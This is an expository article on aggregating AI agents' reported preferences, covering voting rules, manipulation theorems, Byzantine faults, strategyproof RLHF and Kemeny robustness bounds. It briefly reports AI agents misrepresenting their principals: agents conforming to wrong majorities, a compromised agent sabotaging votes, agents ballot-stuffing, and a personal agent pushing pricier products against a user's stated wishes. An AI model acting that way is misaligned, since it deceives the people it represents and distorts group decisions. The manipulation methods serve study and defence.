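# Robust aggregation of misreported preferences among AI agents

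## What does it mean for agents to misreport preferences?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning what several parties say they want into one decision. Voting is its best-known form. AI agents, programs built on large language models that act on somebody's behalf, now take part in such decisions too. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, July 2026) describes Habermolt, a public platform on which each participant's agent interviews that person, joins debates in their absence and ranks the statements that the agents propose. The highest-ranked statement wins. The decision can only be as good as the rankings, and a ranking may differ from what the person wants for several reasons, some of which involve no intent to deceive.

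Suppose nineteen households share an apartment building, and the repair fund can pay for one of three plans: a new lift (A), roof insulation (B) or new water pipes (C). Each household sends an AI agent to decide for it. The household is the agent's principal, the party whose wishes the agent is meant to represent, so the agent's true preferences are those of its household.

### Ballots, profiles and voting rules

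An agent's ballot is what it reports about its preferences. A ballot can be the name of one plan, a grade for each plan, or a paragraph of prose. In the building example, it is a ranking of all three plans, best first, so BCA means insulation, then pipes, then lift. The profile is all the agents' ballots together. A voting rule is a function that assigns a winning option or a group ranking to every possible profile. These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, which uses the term "voting method" for a voting rule. A misreport is a ballot that differs from the agent's true preferences, whatever the reason.

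Let the nineteen agents all be honest, and let their ballots be these:

| Agents | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABC |
| 4 | ACB |
| 2 | BAC |
| 4 | BCA |
| 6 | CBA |

Plurality counts only first-place rankings. The Borda count gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second place. Pairwise majority compares the plans two at a time and picks the one that beats both others, if there is one. Voting theorists call that plan the Condorcet winner.

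| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 7 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Borda (points) | 16 | 21 | 20 | B |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

Nobody has lied, and each plan wins under one of the rules. The case for the lift looks weak, since ten of the nineteen households rank it last. Choosing between the other two plans is harder. The pipes beat each rival by 10 to 9, while the insulation beats the lift by 12 to 7 but loses to the pipes by one vote. Condorcet would have chosen the pipes and Borda the insulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their dispute as still unsettled. The dispute would not arise with only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to added support.

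Another weakness of pairwise majority is that it may not produce a clear winner. If three agents submit the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Every plan therefore loses to another, even though each agent's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the agents vote on two plans at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.

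How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on the voters. If every ranking is equally likely, seven voters with five options produce a cycle 21.5 percent of the time. Records of real elections seem to contain few cycles, though researchers dispute the count because ballots seldom show how voters would decide every pair. A rule meant for general use still needs a way to handle them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares rules including ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by ignoring the majority with the narrowest margin. Black's procedure elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count.

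We can judge the harm a false ballot does by comparing the plan the group selected with the plan the same rule would have selected if every ballot had been true. We can't use the "right" plan as the baseline, because honest ballots do not by themselves single one out.

### Four sources of a false ballot

If the building uses Black's procedure and every agent reports honestly, the pipes win as the Condorcet winner. Suppose one of the four agents whose true ranking is BCA (insulation, pipes, lift) submits BAC instead. The lift now beats the pipes by 10 to 9, while the pipes still beat the insulation by 10 to 9 and the insulation still beats the lift. This cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, so the procedure uses the Borda count, and the insulation wins with 21 points to 19 for the pipes and 17 for the lift. The agent could have come to submit this ballot in at least four different ways.

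The agent may have acted from self-interest. Its household's favourite option is insulation, and the agent secured that outcome by ranking the pipes last. A self-interested agent misreports only when this gets it an outcome it prefers, so it needs a fair idea of how the others will vote. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every reasonable voting rule for three or more options, not just Black's procedure, creates some opportunities to gain by misreporting. Principals can also seek an advantage before any vote takes place. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that deliberate over policy on behalf of individuals, and found that agents had more influence when instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative. Low and Duys concede that somebody could sway the outcome in Habermolt by sending in several agents or pushing one toward a more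 extreme position.

An agent may also misreport preferences because it is hostile. For example, an intruder might control the agent and want the residents to quarrel, so a voting cycle would suit the intruder whichever plan is chosen. A hostile agent may submit a ballot that hurts its own household, so removing the benefit of lying will not stop it.

The third possibility is error. The agent knew the household's ranking but swapped two letters, or it gave in to the opinions around it. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports on AI models that did very well on a simple visual test when they took it alone, but confidently gave wrong answers when influenced by a majority. Those models had nothing to gain by answering wrongly.

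Last, the agent may have misunderstood its principal. Suppose the household told the agent that it wanted insulation and dreaded a week without water. The agent concluded that new pipes must rank last, but the household would put up with the week and still prefers pipes to a lift. The ballot then misreports the household's preferences, even though the agent faithfully reported what it believed.

Misunderstanding is probably the most common of the four. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. An agent given the written instructions matched 71 percent of the choices people later made themselves. An agent given only their 13 earlier choices matched 74 percent, and two earlier choices were enough to equal the written instructions.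 Random guessing would match about half. Some of the mismatch must come from people choosing inconsistently, which no agent could fully predict. But agents did about as well with instructions written by an AI as with the choice data, so much of the shortfall with people's own instructions came from their difficulty putting preferences into words. Lotteries are also fairly simple choices. The Collective Intelligence Project, which is building tests of how faithfully agents represent people, expects more errors on questions that involve many trade-offs at once, such as climate legislation.

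A misunderstanding need not scatter evenly around the truth. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model an agent whose reported preference is, on average, a mixture:

reported preference = λ × true preference + (1 − λ) × the model's prior

The prior is the model's assumption about people in general, and the weight λ grows from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. In their example, Alice and Bob are planning a weekend and stand at 80 and 30 on a scale of how quiet they like it. If the prior is 50 and λ is 0.6, Alice's agent reports 68 and Bob's reports 38. Both reports have moved toward the prior, and their average is 53 instead of the true 55. Revealing more takes effort, and Chen and colleagues show that people whose preferences lie on the same side of the prior tend to leave that effort to each other, while people on opposite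 sides reveal more. A principal's self-interest can therefore cause an agent to misunderstand them, which makes the four sources less separate in practice than in theory.

What counts as hostile is also unclear. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for a personal agent that recommends more expensive products to users it infers to be wealthy, even if they have told it not to. The definition assumes only a measurable pattern in the agent's inputs and outputs, not any intention, though the effect on the user is much the same either way.

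Only the principals know their true preferences, but they seem to be poor at noticing when their agents misreport them. Participants in Ellis and Huang's study picked the better of their two agents about as often as they would have by chance. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes participants who endorsed their agent's views as their own, even though they and the agent expressed those views in clearly different ways. On Habermolt, people can correct their agent at any time, but Low and Duys found that getting them to come back and do so was at least as hard as representing them initially.

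The person or program counting the ballots has even less information. Of the three BAC ballots now in the profile, two come from households that really do want insulation, then the lift, then the pipes, and the third is false. Because a household could honestly hold any ranking, the counter can't tell from a ballot alone whether it is false, let alone what kind of misreport it is. That would take other evidence, such as the household's past choices or a record of its conversation with the agent. The kind of misreport matters because the remedies differ. Better incentives may restrain a self-interested agent but won't correct one that misheard.

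### The Byzantine fault model

Computer scientists faced a similar difficulty with machines whose parts fail unpredictably, and they handled it by ignoring the causes of failure. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent, named after this story, may behave in any way, whether from malice or because of a broken circuit. It may lie, keep silent or send different messages to different agents. An honest agent follows the procedure and reports its true preferences. Of the n agents, at most t may be Byzantine. The designer fixes t in advance without knowing which agents will be Byzantine.

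The usual standard has three properties. Agreement means that all honest agents decide the same thing. Validity means that the decision respects the honest agents' inputs. Liveness means that the agents reach a decision. Lamport and colleagues secure liveness by assuming that every message sent arrives and that receivers notice when a traitor sends none, so they can use a default value instead.

If the agents send their ballots to each other instead of to a trusted counter, they may disagree about the result. Suppose the deviant agent in the building sends its true ballot, BCA, to half of the others and BAC to the rest. All of the others apply Black's procedure correctly, but the first half find that the pipes have won and the second half find that the insulation has.

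Three agents cannot solve this problem by comparing what they received. Suppose agent 1 sends its ballot to agents 2 and 3. Agent 2 receives BCA, but agent 3 tells it, "I received BAC." Either agent 3 is lying or agent 1 sent two different ballots, and agent 2 cannot tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. If agent 1 is honest, validity requires agent 2 to record BCA. Since agent 2 cannot rule this out, it must always record the ballot it received directly from agent 1. The same reasoning applies to agent 3. So when agent 1 lies by sending them different ballots, the two honest agents record different ballots and fail to agree.

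A fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three receivers now has three reports of agent 1's ballot, its own and two passed on, and takes the majority, or a default if there is none. If one receiver lies, the two honest reports outvote it. If agent 1 lies, the three receivers still hold the same three reports and reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with unsigned messages, n agents can tolerate t traitors only if n exceeds 3t. If some procedure could handle t traitors among 3t agents or fewer, three agents could each simulate a third of that group and tolerate one traitor, which the argument above rules out. The nineteen agents in the building can therefore tolerate at most six Byzantine members. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because nobody can then misquote a ballot, and two conflicting ballots under one signature expose the sender.

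This gives the agents a common profile in which every honest ballot appears as sent. The profile may still misstate preferences, because a Byzantine agent that sends BAC to everyone has its ballot counted like any other. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from bringing about a bad plan, but they declined to define "bad". They noted that in a majority vote between attack and retreat, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice is bad. This argument mostly fails when there are three plans and a possible cycle, so a group ranking needs its own validity condition.

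An agent that misreports counts toward t whatever its intentions, so one that misread its household is as faulty as a saboteur. In Ellis and Huang's results, the agent with written instructions got nearly four choices in thirteen wrong on average. Judged by those results, a strict reading of the model would class most agents as faulty, far more than the third that the theorem allows.

### Answers and preferences

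The residents might also ask their agents which plan will cost the least. They could count the replies in the same way, but each reply would be right or wrong whatever the group thinks, and builders' quotes and the final invoice would show which agents were wrong. If an agent misreports which plan its household wants, there is usually no such outside evidence to check the report against.

When a question has a correct answer independent of the votes, theorists can judge a voting rule by how often it finds that answer. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if there are two possible answers, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each agent is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of nineteen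 about 81 percent. No such calculation is possible for preferences, because the nineteen households are not estimating a single fact. Theorists instead judge a rule for preferences by its procedure, for instance by whether it treats all voters alike.

Preferences are easy to confuse with answers to factual questions. Conitzer and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models on people's judgements of their output, assumes that everybody's preferences reflect one true reward function, with some noise. This treats preferences as answers that can be right or wrong. Many preferences do also rest on beliefs that can be tested. For example, a household may want new pipes only because it thinks the old ones are about to burst, which a plumber can check.

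The difference determines what a counter may do with a ballot that stands out. When agents estimate a cost, a figure far from all the others is probably a mistake, and dropping it tends to improve the estimate. In the honest profile, BAC stands out as the rarest of the five rankings, but the two households that submitted it were reporting their true preferences.

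## Can a voting rule remove the incentive to lie?

A voting rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever ballots the others submit. Under such a rule, a self-interested agent would have no reason to hide what its household wants or to guess how the others will vote. Very few rules are strategyproof, and those that are have other serious faults.

Under the Borda count, an agent can gain by lying even when there are only four agents. Suppose the building's plans are the lift (A), the insulation (B) and the pipes (C). Two agents rank them ABC, two rank them BAC, and alphabetical order breaks ties. The lift and the insulation get six points each and the pipes get none, so the lift wins the tie. If one of the agents that prefer the insulation reports BCA instead, the lift loses the point it got from that agent's second place, and the insulation wins by 6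 to 5.

The other agents can do the same. If all four rank their favourite's rival last, the plans tie at four points each. The lift still wins because ties are broken alphabetically, but reverse alphabetical order would select new pipes, the plan all four households like least.

*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives several reasons to object to strategic voting, though some political theorists see little harm in it. A popular option can lose merely because everybody expects it to lose, and nobody can tell from the ballots how popular it was. Well-informed voters gain at the expense of the rest. Even if everyone manipulates equally well, they all spend effort they could have put to better use.

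### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved independently that the trouble is not peculiar to Borda. Their theorem covers every rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more options and accepts any ranking as a ballot. In Conitzer and Walsh's formulation, each such rule has at least one of these properties:

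- It is dictatorial: the favourite of one fixed agent wins under every profile.
- It is imposing: some option does not win under any profile.
- It is manipulable: under at least one profile, some agent gains by misreporting.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a slightly sharper version: a rule without a dictator can avoid manipulation only if at most two options can ever win. Majority voting between two plans meets this condition and is strategyproof. The building could strike one plan off the list and hold an honest vote on the other two, but choosing which plan to strike off would then matter more than the vote.

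A proof for two agents and three options shows why one agent must be a dictator. Suppose the rule is strategyproof and each of A, B and C can win. Once agent 1's ballot is fixed, agent 2's "menu" is the set of options that agent 2 can make win. If agent 2 votes honestly, it must get its favourite option on the menu, because otherwise it would gain by submitting the ballot that makes that option win.

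Agent 1's top option, say A, is always on the menu. A wins under some profile, so agent 1 can get A against some ballot of agent 2. Since agent 1 cannot gain by lying, its honest ballot must also get A against that ballot.

The menu depends only on which option agent 1 puts first. Suppose instead that B were on the menu when agent 1 submits ABC but not when it submits ACB. If agent 2 ranks B first and A second, it would get B in the first case and A in the second. Agent 1 would then gain by submitting ACB when its true ranking is ABC.

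The menu also can't contain exactly two options. Suppose it contains A and B but not C when agent 1 puts A on top. Let agent 1's true ranking be ACB and agent 2's be CBA. Agent 2 then chooses B, which agent 1 likes least. If agent 1 had put C on top instead, C would have been on the menu and agent 2 would have chosen it, so agent 1 could have gained by lying. The menu must therefore be either agent 1's top option alone or all three options.

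The menu that agent 1's ballot leaves for agent 2 must also be of the same kind for every ballot. Imagine that a ballot with A on top left only A, while a ballot with B on top left all three options. If agent 1's true ranking were BAC and agent 2 wanted C, agent 1 would get C by voting honestly and A, which it prefers to C, by putting A on top. So the menu either always contains only agent 1's top option, which makes agent 1 a dictator, or always contains every option, which makes agent 2 a dictator. Induction extends the argument to more agents.

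### Other ballots and other outcomes

Replacing rankings with grades, approvals or paragraphs of prose does not remove the incentive to lie. Gibbard's 1973 result applies to any procedure in which participants choose actions and the actions together determine the outcome. Unless the procedure has a dictator or at most two possible outcomes, some agent will have no action that is best against everything the others might do.

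Under approval voting, for example, each agent approves as many options as it likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose an agent ranks ABC, there are two other voters, and ties are again broken alphabetically. If one of the others approves A and B and the other approves only B, the agent should approve only A, which then ties with B and wins. If one approves only C and the other approves B and C, the agent should approve both A and B, or C will win. Both ballots fit the ranking ABC, so neither is really a lie, but the agent still has to guess what the others will do. An agent deciding how strongly to word its household's objection to the lift has to guess too.

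Another idea is to allow ties. The original theorem assumes a single winner, but *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) extends it to rules that return a set of winners. Agents rank options, not sets, so the paper counts a misreport as profitable if the change in the winning set would please either an optimist, who judges a set by its best option, or a pessimist, who judges it by its worst.

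They prove that with three or more options, every rule is manipulable in this sense unless it has a dictator, excludes some option altogether, or can produce ties even when the agents almost agree. Agents almost agree when all but one submit the same ranking and the last either submits it too or swaps only its top two options.

Suppose the nineteen agents elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declare a tie between all three plans. Their honest ballots elect the pipes. If one BCA agent submits BAC instead, it creates a cycle and therefore a tie. An optimistic agent would prefer the tie because the insulation might now win. But the building can pay for only one plan, so the tie has to be broken. Conitzer and Walsh point out that adding a fixed tie-break produces a rule with a single winner, to which the original theorem applies.

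Until recently nobody knew whether rules that output a whole ranking could do better. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that each agent wants the group ranking to have a small Kendall tau distance from its own. This distance is the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can bring the group ranking closer to its true ranking by misreporting. Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule can both treat all agents alike and rank one option above another whenever every agent does. The proof covers five or more options with an even number of agents, and four options with a number of agents divisible by four.

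A computer proved the two base cases. With two agents and five options there are 14,400 profiles, and the rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. Lederer wrote the requirements as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that nothing satisfies it. If a suitable rule existed for more options, or for a multiple of the number of agents, it could be used to build one for the small case, so the impossibility also holds for those larger cases. The proof checker Isabelle confirmed the whole argument.

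The result does not hold for three options. In that case, choosing the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all ballots, is strategyproof in Lederer's sense with a suitable tie-break. For the building's honest profile, the Kemeny ranking is CBA, which differs from BCA in one pair. If one BCA agent submits BAC instead, CBA and BAC tie at a total distance of 26. If the tie-break then selects BAC, insulation moves to the top, but the group ranking still differs from BCA in one pair because it puts the lift above the pipes. The false ballot therefore doesn't help an agent that counts differing pairs, but it does help one that cares only about which plan the building pays for.

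With an odd number of agents, the answer can depend on how many there are. For four options, Lederer found rules that meet all the conditions with three or five agents, but proved that with nineteen agents, no strategyproof rule always follows the pairwise majorities when these form a ranking.

Lederer also studied how much an agent can gain by lying, measuring its benefit as the number of pairs of options that the group ranking orders the same way as the agent's true ranking. With six options, lying under the Kemeny rule can multiply this benefit by at least nine in the worst case. The less familiar Minimal Compromise rule, which orders options by the worst position any agent gives them, limits the factor to four.

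### Restricted preferences, payments and chance

The theorem assumes that agents may hold any ranking. If the options lie on a line and everybody prefers options closer to their own favourite, preferences are "single-peaked", and choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. A vote on how much to spend on repairs might well meet this condition. The vote on the three plans does not, because each plan is somebody's last choice, and single-peaked preferences over three options require one that nobody ranks last. Rejecting ballots that do not fit the pattern merely forces voters to misreport, as Conitzer and Walsh observe.

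Payments can also remove the incentive to lie. Suppose insulation is worth $900 to one household, and the lift is worth $500 and $300 to two others. Each states a value, the plan with the highest total wins, and a household whose report changes the winner pays for the loss this causes the others. With truthful reports, insulation wins by $900 to $800. If the $500 household claimed $700, the lift would win, but the household would owe $600, which is more than the lift is worth to it.

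This works because money restricts the preferences people can have, since everybody would rather pay less. It fails if the two lift households collude. If both claim $2,000, dropping either claim would not change the result, so they get the lift and pay nothing. The scheme also gives more say to those who can afford to pay. Several research groups have designed payments for the people whose judgements train language models, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes payments as often impractical.

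Sending extra agents is harder to prevent than misreporting, and Low and Duys conceded that Habermolt is vulnerable to it. According to Conitzer and Walsh, rules under which nobody gains by voting more than once are even more limited than strategyproof rules. They note that single-peaked preferences allow a very appealing strategyproof rule, but not a very appealing rule that also removes the gain from voting more than once.

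A more general way to remove the incentive to lie is to choose the winner partly at random. One strategyproof method is to draw a single ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. In both cases a false ballot can hurt the agent that submits it but never help. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules that either depend on one agent's ballot or allow only two options to win. He required honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits an agent's ranking, since a ranking alone does not determine which gambles the agent would accept.

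With honest ballots from the building, drawing one ballot gives the lift a 37 percent chance of winning, although most households rank it last. Drawing a pair of plans gives the pipes a two-thirds chance, the insulation one third and the lift none. But if the list had two more plans that everybody disliked, the draw could land on those two, and one of them would win. Gibbard showed that if a rule must never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, only random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie. Random dictatorship draws one ballot, with fixed chances for each agent.

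Random dictatorship is also hard to extend to agents who are indifferent between some options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's result implies that no strategyproof lottery always elects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes.

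### Computational hardness

In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed computational difficulty as a different barrier to lying. Perhaps it is acceptable for a rule to reward some lies if finding them takes too much computation. In their model, as Conitzer and Walsh describe it, one agent knows everybody else's ballots and must determine whether any ballot it could cast would make a chosen option win.

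For many rules, an agent can easily find out whether any ballot would elect its chosen option. It puts that option first, then fills each next position with any option that can go there without making the chosen one lose. In the four-agent Borda example, an agent trying to elect B puts B first. With A second, A would win the tie, so the agent puts C second instead and B wins. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that this method always finds a successful ballot, if one exists, for plurality, Borda and several other rules.

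They also found a rule for which the problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Later researchers proved that the problem is also NP-hard under ranked pairs and the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Under Borda and Black's procedure, one agent can easily compute its best lie, but coordinating the lies of two agents is NP-hard.

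None of this protects a small group. The hardness results for unweighted ballots assume that the number of options can grow without limit. Three plans have six possible rankings, five have 120, and eight have 40,320, so a program can try them all. If the rule treats all agents alike, even six colluding agents choosing among three plans have only 462 combinations of ballots to consider.

Weighted votes are an exception. If households had votes in proportion to their floor area, a coalition might have to split its weight almost exactly in half to defeat two rival plans, and finding such a split is NP-hard even with three options. The problem is hard only when the weights are large numbers, because a standard method solves it quickly for small ones.

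NP-hardness also describes the worst case, which a manipulator rarely needs to solve. For the single transferable vote, Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm that takes about 1.62 times as long with each additional option. Twenty options multiply the work by roughly 15,000, while the number of possible rankings exceeds two quintillion. In experiments, the algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of options. Under Borda, a coalition using a simple method needs at most one more liar than it would with the best possible plan.

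Mossel and Rácz also proved that opportunities to manipulate are not negligibly rare. Under any rule that differs substantially from all the strategyproof ones, the probability that a random profile is manipulable shrinks no faster than polynomially as agents and options are added. A large electorate offers some protection against small coalitions. For a large class of rules, and under certain assumptions about how votes are distributed, a coalition that grows more slowly than the square root of the electorate can almost never change the result, while one that grows faster almost always can.

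The model assumes that a lying agent knows the other ballots. Keeping ballots secret until the count may therefore protect a small group better than a complicated rule would, though agents that can predict each other's votes would weaken this protection. Only experiments can show whether language models actually look for profitable lies.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues worked out how much worse the results get when reinforcement learning from human feedback must be strategyproof. In their model, k people compare pairs of outputs, and each person values an output as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. An algorithm estimates these weights and chooses the policy (the system's way of responding) that is best for people on average.

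Existing methods reward lying, as a simple example shows. Suppose Ann cares only about brevity and Ben only about caution. Response *a* scores 0.5 on both, while response *b* scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caution. If both report honestly, *a* wins by 1 to 0.75. If Ann pretends to dislike caution as much as Ben likes it, their reports cancel out on caution, and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Ann's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

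In the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of people. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this bound from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by treating the learning algorithm as a voting rule, which must then follow one person or restrict itself to two options. Suppose there are nineteen people and the algorithm follows one of them, who gets a benefit of 1 from a policy that is worthless to the others. Another policy would give that person slightly less than 1 and everyone else 1. The algorithm then achieves about 5 percent of the best possible average benefit. More data won't help, because the loss does not come from misjudging anyone's preferences. In ordinary disagreements, though, the loss may be much smaller.

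The Pessimistic Median of MLEs algorithm is designed to do better under a weaker requirement and the added assumption that policies can vary each feature independently of the others, up to fixed limits. It estimates each person's weights with a margin of error, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

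This assumption explains why the theorem does not apply to the method. With perfect estimates, the best policy pushes each feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on whether the feature's median weight is positive or negative. In effect, people hold a separate majority vote between two options for each feature. The assumption fails when features conflict, as when an answer cannot be both very short and complete.

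With imperfect estimates a small incentive to lie remains. If d is the number of features and s the number of comparisons each person makes, the possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/s), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It also depends on how well a person's comparisons cover all the policies that might result. The policy's shortfall from the best average benefit is, leaving out constants and logarithms, at most

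√(d/k) + c × k√(d/s)

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and in their analysis it shrinks as more people take part. Where a few people care intensely about a feature that most others slightly dislike, median and average could stay far apart. The second term grows with k, so to keep it constant when twice as many people take part, each must make four times as many comparisons.

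Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, settle for a weaker guarantee. They start from the finding that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, without the usual penalty for straying from the original model, selects the option with the highest Borda score, so the four-agent example also shows how to manipulate it. They would prefer each option to win with a probability equal to its share of first places, as happens when a ballot drawn at random decides the winner. But training data usually consist of pairwise comparisons, which do not reveal those shares. For example, every comparison splits evenly if half the people rank the options ABC and half CBA, and also if half rank them BAC and half CAB, but A has half the first places in the first case and none in the second.

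Their algorithm instead uses an upper limit on each option's share of first places, which is its share of the vote in its worst pairwise contest. It sets probabilities in proportion to these limits. In the building's honest profile, the worst results are 7 votes out of 19 for the lift, 9 for the insulation and 10 for the pipes, which give probabilities of about 27, 35 and 38 percent. If one BCA agent submits BAC, the insulation's chance rises only from 35 to 36 percent, whereas the same ballot changed the winner under Black's procedure.

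If all four BCA agents submit BAC, the insulation's chance rises to 41 percent. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the first places can never push its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. For the six agents that put insulation first, this general limit is 66 percent, and a tighter limit based on the actual comparisons is exactly 41 percent. The guarantee limits how over-represented a group can become but, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, does not remove an individual's incentive to misreport.

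A variant of a new algorithm was tested on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Lying raised a group's chance of getting its favourite film by 6.1 percentage points on average under the standard method, and by less than 0.1 points under one setting of the variant. Such protection can make the choices less satisfying to people. The standard method's choices beat a random film in 78 percent of comparisons, against 60 percent for the most proportional version of the new algorithm.

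### Agents that want to spoil the outcome

A voting rule can give an agent an incentive to be honest only if the agent wants something the rule can give or withhold. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work on this basis from research on adversarial data, where a fraction of the comparisons may be false for any reason and the algorithm must limit the damage. A hostile agent might prefer whichever plan causes the most trouble, and a strategyproof rule would then give it no incentive to lie about that preference.

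Limiting the gains from lying can make sabotage easier. Minimal Compromise had the smallest such gains among the rules Lederer examined. But it orders options by their worst position on any ballot, so one hostile agent can put any plan last or tied for last by ranking it last. Dictatorship, the extreme case, is perfectly strategyproof, but if the dictator is hostile, the other eighteen ballots have no effect.

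## How far can a minority of false ballots move the result?

Incentives cannot restrain an agent that wants to do harm, but the voting rule can limit the harm. Suppose a trusted counter receives one ballot from each of n agents. Up to t ballots may be false in any way, and the agents that submit them may coordinate. The counter does not know which ballots are false.

Suppose 100 agents are choosing between A and B. Eighty are honest, of whom 50 prefer A and 30 prefer B. The other 20 are Byzantine and vote for B, so the count is tied at 50 to 50. If the tie-break picks B, the result goes against the preference of 50 honest agents, 1.67 times the 30 it would have gone against if A had won.

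No counting rule can reliably pick the better option here, because the ballots would be identical if 50 honest agents preferred B, 30 preferred A and the Byzantine agents voted for A. Any fixed tie-break picks the worse option in one of the two cases. A coin toss would disappoint 40 honest agents on average, 1.33 times as many as the better option would, but it can still pick the worse one.

### The bound for Kemeny rankings

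With t false ballots, the same tie arises when n/2 honest agents prefer one option and n/2 − t prefer the other. The ratio is then n/(n − 2t). The formula also holds for whole rankings if we measure honest disagreement as the sum of the Kendall tau distances between the group ranking and each honest ballot. The Kemeny ranking of the honest ballots minimizes this sum, but the counter cannot compute that ranking without knowing which ballots are honest.

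In *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018) prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a total below n/(n − 2t) times the minimum. To extend the two-option argument to longer lists, they let the two camps submit opposite rankings. A counter could weaken that attack by choosing a compromise. If 50 honest agents submit ABCD and 30 submit DCBA, the ranking BDAC differs from each camp's on three of the six pairs, so its total is only 1.33 times the minimum. But the bound holds in full if the agents disagree only about whether A or B comes first, because no compromise is then possible.

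A counter can always achieve this bound by computing K, the Kemeny ranking of all the ballots it receives, including the false ones. Let H be the Kemeny ranking of the honest ballots alone, d(H, K) the distance between H and K, and D(X) the total distance from a ranking X to the honest ballots.

K has the smallest total distance to all n ballots. If it is further than H from the honest ballots, it must make up the difference by being closer to the false ones. It can be closer to each false ballot by at most d(H, K), so

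D(K) − D(H) ≤ t × d(H, K)

Kendall tau distance also obeys the triangle inequality: going from H to K by way of an honest ballot is never shorter than going directly. Adding this up over the n − t honest ballots gives

(n − t) × d(H, K) ≤ D(H) + D(K)

Combining the two inequalities to eliminate d(H, K) gives (n − 2t) × D(K) ≤ n × D(H), or

D(K) ≤ n/(n − 2t) × D(H)

The argument holds whenever fewer than half the ballots are false. If the honest agents all submit the same ranking, D(H) is zero, so D(K) is zero and the false ballots do not change the result.

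| False ballots out of 100 | Honest split that produces a tie | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–49 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 50–45 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 50–40 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50–30 | 1.67 |
| 33 | 50–17 | 2.94 |
| 40 | 50–10 | 5 |
| 49 | 50–1 | 50 |

Melnyk and colleagues stop at a ratio of about 3 because they study groups of agents without a trusted counter, and such a group can tolerate Byzantine agents only if they make up less than a third of it.

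False ballots can also do harm without producing a tie. Suppose the counter receives 40 ballots for ABC, 40 for CAB and 20 for BCA, and ten of the 100 are false. The majorities form a cycle, with A beating B by 80 to 20, B beating C by 60 to 40, and C beating A by 60 to 40. If the ten false ballots are among those for CAB, the best ranking for the honest agents is ABC. If they are among those for ABC, it is CAB. If the counter guesses wrong, the honest agents' total disagreement with the result rises from 100 to 120. With three options, such cycles do less damage than ties, but Melnyk and colleagues calculate that the damage approaches the same bound as the number of options grows.

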